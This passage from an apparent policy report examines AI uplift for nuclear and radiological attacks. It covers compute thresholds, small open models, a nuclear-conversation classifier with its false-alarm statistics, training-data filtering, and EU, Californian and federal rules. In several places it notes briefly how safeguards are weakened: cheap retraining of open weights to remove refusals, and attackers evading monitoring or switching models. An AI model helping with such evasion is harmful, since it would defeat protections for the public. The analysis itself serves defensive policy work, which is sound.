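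Neither figure comes from tests of nuclear knowledge. Erben and colleagues think the European one was probably meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced of the time. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

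### How a fixed figure ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. One way to make such an estimate, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses as a check, is to find a later model that matches an earlier one and compare their training compute. If a capability takes *C* operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes *C* / *r*^*t*. For a capability that takes 10^25 operations at the start, this gives:

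| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last figure is hard to believe. A gaming graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second would complete 4.6 × 10^19 operations in about five days, and nobody seems to have matched a leading 2023 model that way. The highest estimated rate therefore probably does not hold for years. But even at the slowest rate, a developer could match the original capability after one year with a third of the compute, which would put the new model well below the threshold.

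Leading developers use more compute every year. Erben and colleagues estimate that compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At 4.5 times a year, the compute for a leading training run would grow from 10^25 operations to about 9 × 10^26 in three years. That is close to the roughly 10^27 that EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives for today's leading models.

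A fixed threshold therefore becomes too high to catch a given capability and too low to single out the leading models. Erben and colleagues were more worried about the leading models, and recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, a spread that makes it hard to plan around a fixed number.

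Raising the threshold is a problem for nuclear risk because the guards at a nuclear site do not get better when the leading models do. If some level of capability gives an attacker real help, it will probably still do so when models with that capability are cheap and common, and by then a higher threshold will not cover them. Erben and colleagues accept that capabilities will spread this way and want regulators to respond mainly by other means. The AI Act already allows for this, since European officials can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold, however, would bring in many old and harmless models.

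*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the European Commission's priorities for the year. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the state's definitions. A proposed US cutoff of 10^25 has drawn the opposite complaint from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who said on November 30 that its costs would weigh most on smaller developers.

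Neither the European nor the Californian figure counts the compute a model uses to answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes roughly correcting for this by adding the logarithms of training compute and answering compute, each with its own weight. With equal weights, using ten times as much compute to answer would make up for training with a tenth as much. This is difficult to apply because users can decide how long a model reasons, and if they have downloaded it, nobody else knows what they chose.

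Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. This is a fair criticism of using compute to rank closely matched models. But large differences in compute still indicate differences in capability. If two models are trained in the same month and one uses a thousandth of the other's compute, it will almost certainly be weaker.

### What small models can now do

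*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) used scores from a public leaderboard to average the results of more than 5,000 open models on six tests, including tests of mathematics, science and following instructions. The model size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52 percent, so 35 percent was a middling result.

The paper appeared in January, but its data seem to end around May 2025. For each score and date, Puri took the models that did at least that well and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. That size would have dropped without any further progress if people had uploaded many near-copies of one good small model. Some developers may also have tuned their models to the tests, as Puri acknowledges.

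In 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

Puri then estimated the computing needed for several kinds of digital harm, including disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning fraud. Ten older data-center chips, available on eBay for a few thousand dollars, would be enough for all of them. This assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the work, which Puri says nobody has fully proven. The estimate also does not apply to nuclear harm. A convincing cloned voice is most of what a fraudster needs, but someone with a convincing plan for a theft would still have to get past the guards. Puri makes a similar point about biology, where an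 attacker with a design for a virus would still need a laboratory.

### A small model's higher score on a chemistry test

One example in Amazon's reports is easy to misread. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 0.71 on a test of knowledge related to chemical hazards, according to Krishna and colleagues, while the larger and older Nova Premier scored 0.66. The two models scored within two percentage points of each other on four biology tests.

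The comparison is a reasonable example of a smaller model catching up with a larger one, but a weak measurement of it. The test has 408 questions, so the gap is about 20 answers. If the questions were a random sample and the two scores were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Lite's score was also its best across three settings for reasoning length. And "small" is relative here, because Amazon describes both models as "frontier-scale" and does not seem to have published either one's parameter count.

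The score does not measure uplift, because the test had no human participants. Sensitive information was also removed from the test before its release, so a model could do well without knowing anything that would help an attacker.

This comparison also isn't about nuclear risk. Krishna and colleagues mention one radiochemical topic among several chemical and biological ones in Premier's test questions, but they report no separate nuclear or radiological score. Such tests may also predict little. Amazon's study with human participants found no material uplift from Lite in chemistry, even though Lite had beaten Premier on the chemistry tests. It did find some for radiological weapons, which none of the automated tests measured separately.

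### Do the largest or the smallest models matter more?

People who worry most about the largest models argue that knowing facts is seldom the hard part of a nuclear plot. In their view, a planner needs help combining many sources, recognizing bad ideas, and keeping a long project on course, and the most capable models are better at this. The advantage may hardly show on a knowledge test. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time and another 95 percent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Over 50 steps, the better model succeeds about 61 percent of the time (0.99 to the 50th power) and the other about 8 percent. Real mistakes are often fixable, so the true gap would probably be smaller, but models that differ by only four points on a quiz can still differ greatly on long tasks.

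Those who worry most about small models reply that a person can run one at home, where no company can monitor its use. Puri expects attackers to turn to such models as well-known services get better at catching them, and mentions accounts that OpenAI shut down over cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that models that run on a personal computer are accessible to billions of people.

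However, anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a large model privately too. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, roughly the combined memory of sixteen top gaming graphics cards. A small state or a well-funded group could buy that many. The low cost of small models therefore matters most for lone attackers, who are also the least likely to obtain fissile material. This makes the argument about small models stronger for radiological weapons than for a nuclear explosion.

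Much of this disagreement arises because the argument about large models concerns the most capable help anyone can get, while the argument about small ones concerns how many people can get help unobserved. The added risk depends on both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups evade the monitoring of a large hosted model, and its help raises each group's chance of success by 4 in 1,000. Thirty other groups use a small model in private, which raises each group's chance by 0.1 in 1,000.

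large model: 2 × 0.004 = 0.008 expected successes

small model: 30 × 0.0001 = 0.003 expected successes

The large model adds more risk this year. If a new small model matches today's large one next year and the same thirty groups use it, it will add 30 × 0.004, or 0.12 expected successes, fifteen times what the large model adds now. On these assumptions, tests of the largest models matter partly as a warning about later small ones.

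People still disagree about whether a model needs a minimum level of capability to give useful help with a nuclear plot, and whether small models have reached that level. General test scores cannot settle either question.

### What a trial across model sizes would need

A trial could test this directly by giving groups of people models of different sizes. The models should come from one family, with the same training text and methods, because otherwise better data or a newer design might explain a difference between groups. Everyone should have a search engine, and one group should have nothing else. The models should run without refusal training, since a small model that answers could otherwise look more capable than a large one that refuses. Some of the substitute tasks should last for days, because a short quiz would hide the advantage that large models are supposed to have. Graders with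 security clearance should mark the work without knowing who had which model.

The organizers would also need a group that used the small model with longer reasoning and better tools. If that group did as well as the large-model group, parameter count would be a poor guide to danger even within one model family.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the nuclear part of Amazon's trial, which had 135 people. Suppose graders score plans from 0 to 10 and the scores have a standard deviation of two points. By a standard formula, the trial would need about 63 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference between two groups. Models of neighboring sizes may differ by only half a point, and detecting that would take about 250 people per group. With three model sizes and a search-only group, the trial would need about 1,000 people, and more if it included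 the group with better tools or allowed for the number of comparisons.

That trial, apparently the only large public one with a separate nuclear result, tested a single model, so it cannot show how uplift changes with size. A company or government may have privately compared models of different sizes. If so, it would need to repeat the comparison regularly, because a small model released a year later might do as well as the largest one tested.

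## Which safeguards and rules would reduce the risk?

Better protection of nuclear sites and material would probably do the most to prevent a nuclear explosion, because it works whichever AI model an attacker uses. Safeguards on a model affect only the people who use that model, though they cost far less than guards and fences. Laws could make more companies adopt such safeguards. But the laws and bills so far put most duties on large developers, and some would require little of a lesser-known company even if its model were dangerous.

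### A filter built from a government list

Anthropic's classifier, announced on August 21, 2025, is the best-documented safeguard aimed specifically at nuclear weapons. It is meant to distinguish a scientist who asks Claude about reactors from a spy who wants weapons secrets, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). After a year of classified red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a program that labels conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter sorts email.

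NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

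Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2 percent of prompts correctly, which most news reports give as "96 percent accuracy."

These figures also show roughly what was in the test. If the classifier never flagged a harmless prompt, all its mistakes were worrying prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2 percent of the worrying prompts, and those misses made up 3.8 percent of all labels, so about 73 percent of the prompts were worrying (3.8 / 5.2). In a test of 300 prompts, that means about 220 worrying ones, of which it missed about 11, and about 80 harmless ones. No false alarms on 80 harmless prompts is a good result, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of harmless prompts would still have about a 5 percent chance of achieving it.

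Anthropic then tried the classifier on a share of real conversations with Claude, where it made mistakes it had not made in the test. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which reviews groups of flagged conversations, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were deliberately sending Claude worrying prompts and did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but professional testers' prompts may resemble the invented ones more than a real attacker's would. Anthropic has not said that the classifier has caught an attacker, and its later report on misuse contained no nuclear case.

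A spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily use the tool, but more than a year later none seems to have announced using it. Anthropic's offer to share its method through the Frontier Model Forum was unlikely to reach the companies that worry critics most, and NNSA seems very unlikely to share its warning signs with a company in Beijing.

### How many false alarms to expect

An accuracy of 96 percent means little unless we know how rare worrying conversations are. Suppose that 10 in every million conversations are worrying (an invented figure) and that a filter misclassifies 4 percent of both worrying and harmless conversations. For every million conversations, it will catch nine or ten of the worrying ones and also flag about 40,000 harmless ones. At two minutes per flagged conversation, reviewing them would take one person about eight months of full-time work.

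Anthropic's test missed some worrying conversations but raised no false alarms, so this example is too pessimistic if that result holds in real use. The table still assumes 10 worrying conversations per million and shows how much the outcome depends on the false-alarm rate. Every row except the first uses the detection rate from Anthropic's test.

| False-alarm rate | Worrying conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are worrying |
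|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (the example above) | 9.6 | 40,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 3.7% (about the highest rate that fits the test) | 9.5 | 37,000 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | About half |
| 0% (the test result) | 9.5 | None | All |

The test cannot show which of the lower rows is closest to the truth. Anthropic would need about 300,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms to show, with the same confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 0.001 percent. It could more easily get a good estimate by counting how many flagged conversations were harmless in real use, where nearly all conversations are. It has not published that count. The false alarms in conversations about the Middle East show that the real rate is above zero.

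Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of such a filter. In this example, a program that never flagged anything would be about 99.999 percent accurate but useless. The 96 percent figure comes from a test in which nearly three quarters of the prompts were worrying, a far higher share than any real service would receive.

Forty thousand false alarms would be a serious problem if each one closed an account, but much less of one if each only prompted a closer look. If a second program cleared 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 95 percent of the real ones, about 400 harmless conversations and nine worrying ones would remain for a person to read. Anthropic's review of grouped conversations is a step of this kind. News events cause bursts of false alarms, though, so reviewers may be busiest during a nuclear crisis.

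### Is the classifier security theater?

Heidy Khlaaf doubts the value of both nuclear testing and the classifier, arguing that Claude has no nuclear secrets to give away because its training data doesn't contain them. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anybody build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater".

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it argued that the physics behind power reactors can also serve weapons, and that it has to watch whether models provide dangerous knowledge as they become more capable. On this view the classifier is partly a precaution against later models, and the case for it does not depend on Claude knowing secrets now. A company that starts work on a filter only once a model is dangerous will probably finish too late.

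A classifier that filters answers can also identify the people asking for them, a benefit that Khlaaf's argument does not address. Somebody who keeps asking a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon may deserve attention even if every reply is useless, as the missile cell in Yemen did when Claude refused its requests.

Khlaaf's argument is stronger on what the public should conclude. A company that announces a safeguard against nuclear weapons makes its product sound powerful and itself sound responsible, and NNSA's involvement makes both impressions more convincing. Outsiders can't check either impression because the red-teaming findings are secret. The announcement is evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously, but not that Claude could have provided dangerous information.

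A more serious limitation is that NNSA's list of warning signs covers weapons development, but not the target selection and planning that most worried the experts in Vienna. A filter for bomb-making questions therefore addresses the part of the problem where the lack of nuclear material already gives the most protection.

### Leaving hazardous text out of training

A developer can also remove hazardous text before training, so that the model never learns it. This is the built-in safeguard most likely to keep working after the model's weights are released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken its safety training by accident. Without refusals, a model can reveal any hazardous material it learned in training. If the developer removed that material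 beforehand, a user would have to find it and teach it to the model.

The best-known experiment on filtering training data concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing material related to biological threats from the training text for some of them. The filtered models did much worse on tests of that subject and as well as the others on unrelated tests. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But the filtered models could still use the information when somebody supplied it in the conversation, as a search tool might.

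This weakness matters for nuclear security because an attacker can give a model public documents about a site and have it combine them, even if it never memorized them. Filtering therefore does little to prevent help with target selection. It might do more against radiological weapons, where lack of knowledge may be a larger obstacle, but nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on nuclear or radiological text.

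Deciding what to remove would also be harder than in biology. Much of the physics is the same for reactors and weapons, so a broad filter would make the model worse for engineers and doctors. A narrow filter would require someone to know which passages are sensitive, and the people who know best can't identify them publicly. NNSA might be able to help, as it did with the classifier, by giving developers a list they could use to filter their training text.

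Filtering training data is useful for a less-known developer because it requires no staff to watch users after release. But it has to happen before training, so it cannot fix a model that people have already downloaded.

### Protecting sites and information

Nuclear operators could make a model less useful to attackers by publishing less. Before adding to its public records, an operator could use an AI model to look for documents that become sensitive when combined. Withholding documents would not remove copies that other people have already made, and residents and journalists use the same documents to find out whether a plant is safe. It therefore seems better to withhold selected documents than to publish less across the board.

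Stronger physical and cyber protection doesn't depend on what an attacker has read or which company's model gave the advice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty groups attempt a nuclear theft, and that help from AI raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Five of them use a service whose filter stops 95 percent of the help, and fifteen use other models. The filter reduces the risk from only those five groups, while stronger protection would apply to all twenty.

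| Measure | Expected successful thefts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.060 |
| Filter on one service, and nobody switches | 0.051 |
| Filter on one service, and the blocked groups switch to an equally good model | 0.060 |
| Security that halves every group's chance | 0.030 |

The filter reduces the risk by about a sixth at best, and not at all if the blocked groups get help elsewhere. Better security halves the whole risk, including the part that has nothing to do with AI. It isn't necessarily the better use of money, because halving every group's chance of success might cost billions while a filter costs very little. But a country with well-guarded material has less to fear from a little-known company carelessly releasing a model.

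Most measures that protect against AI-assisted attacks are familiar. Rules that require two people for a sensitive task still work when an outsider has used a model to deceive one of them. Staff can confirm an unusual instruction through a separate channel, however convincing the message looks. Software flaws need to be fixed sooner now that AI finds them faster.

Radioactive sources are harder to protect because so many ordinary hospitals and factories have them. Sometimes the best protection is to replace them with equipment that contains no radioactive material. For instance, hospitals irradiate some donated blood to disable white cells that could attack the patient. They can do this with an X-ray machine, which has no radioactive source to steal.

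### What European and Californian law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. Signatories must test their models for these risks, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report to European officials. The code's definition of these risks includes help with acquiring weapons or materials, so it covers the theft of fissile material as well as weapon design.

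Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act's duties, as Meta must after announcing in July 2025 that it would not sign. The early signatories included some less-known developers, such as Mistral and Cohere, but no Chinese developer was on the first list. Models below the Act's compute threshold mostly fall outside these duties unless officials decide to include them. Özcan and colleagues note that for open-weight models, whose developers can't easily monitor misuse, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on the models.

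California's law covers nuclear risk more narrowly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Help with planning a theft might count as help in creating a weapon, but a lawyer could argue otherwise. Help with sabotaging a reactor fits the definition even less well.

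The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and also covers serious incidents and whistleblowers, according to Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. It does not set a minimum level of safety for models, so a company could comply by publishing a weak nuclear policy and following it.

Legislators narrowed the law before passing it. In an earlier version, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller startups. By September 2025, the committee reported, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million to address opponents' objections and had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

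Z.ai's 2025 revenue, for example, would have made it large under the earlier threshold but does not under the final one, despite its very high stock market value. If it trained a model above California's compute threshold, it would have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a full safety framework. A company below the compute threshold has none of these duties, whatever its model can do. California might also struggle to enforce any duty against a company in Beijing that puts its weights online.

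New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. For nuclear risk, such a framework is only as useful as the tests behind it, and few developers have done any that the public can examine.

### The bills before Congress

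No federal law yet requires these safeguards, but the Trump administration reviews some new models before release. In August 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American companies' open-weight models were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's rules. The rules were still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said outsiders did not know which models they covered. If the exemption still stands, the review does not cover these open-weight models, which developers can't recall once they are released.

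*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares three federal bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
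| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

How the bills treat less-known developers depends mostly on how they define a frontier model or developer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, had several tiers. Every frontier developer would have had to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Large developers would also have had to report catastrophic risks, including those from models they used only internally. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, a frontier developer was one that used more than 10^26 operations of training compute, and a large one also had $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of spending on AI over three years.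 Most less-known companies would have had no duties.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have described it in terms of "frontier labs" and "frontier models", so it would probably cover a less-known company only if the company's model were among the most capable. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to cover smaller developers. The MONITOR Act's licenses would matter most to a less-known company that wanted to release the weights of an advanced model, because the government could refuse a license before anyone downloaded them.

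Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers sooner. Recent estimates put open-weight models at most seven months behind the most capable models. Unless progress slows sharply, people will therefore be able to download models as capable as today's best well before most of the measures take effect.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The list omits nuclear and radiological weapons, so the government apparently could not use this power to stop the release of a model that testers found gave serious help with a nuclear weapon. The omission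 fits Anthropic's decision to drop the nuclear threshold from its main policy, but seems inconsistent with its work building a nuclear classifier.

### Should small companies be exempt?

The argument for exempting small companies is mainly about cost. If a proper set of safety tests costs $5 million, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a company with $20 million would spend 25%. The larger company might even welcome the rule, because it would drive out competitors. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Representative Franklin, who supported the July FRONTIER Act, praised it for concentrating on the handful of companies with the most powerful models and leaving smaller innovators free to build. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* also exempts startups and very small companies.

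In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's draft bill, though meant for frontier AI, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That is a reasonable worry about a fixed compute threshold, but it doesn't justify exempting a company whose model has turned out to be dangerous.

People who prefer rules based on capability argue that a model that helps somebody steal plutonium is equally dangerous whether its developer earned $50 million or $50 billion last year. Revenue can also be a poor measure of resources. The essay *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* notes that an earlier federal draft would have exempted a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, and gives Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as an example. Özcan and colleagues add that one company can freely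 publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They want developers to release a model's weights only after showing that the risks are manageable, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

Nobody knows what a model can do until somebody has tested it, so even a rule that applies only to dangerous models puts some burden on harmless ones. Governments could keep that burden small by paying for a short screening test and requiring the expensive work only from developers whose models show signs of dangerous capabilities. They could use training compute or general test scores to choose which models to screen, but not to judge whether those models are safe. Open-weight models would have to be screened before release.

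Required testing of AI models would probably work sooner for hacking or biology than for nuclear weapons, because the specialists who could write a good nuclear screening test work mostly for the Department of Energy. Until they write one that the government's AI testing center can use, a lesser-known company could pass every required test even if no one had asked its model about nuclear weapons.
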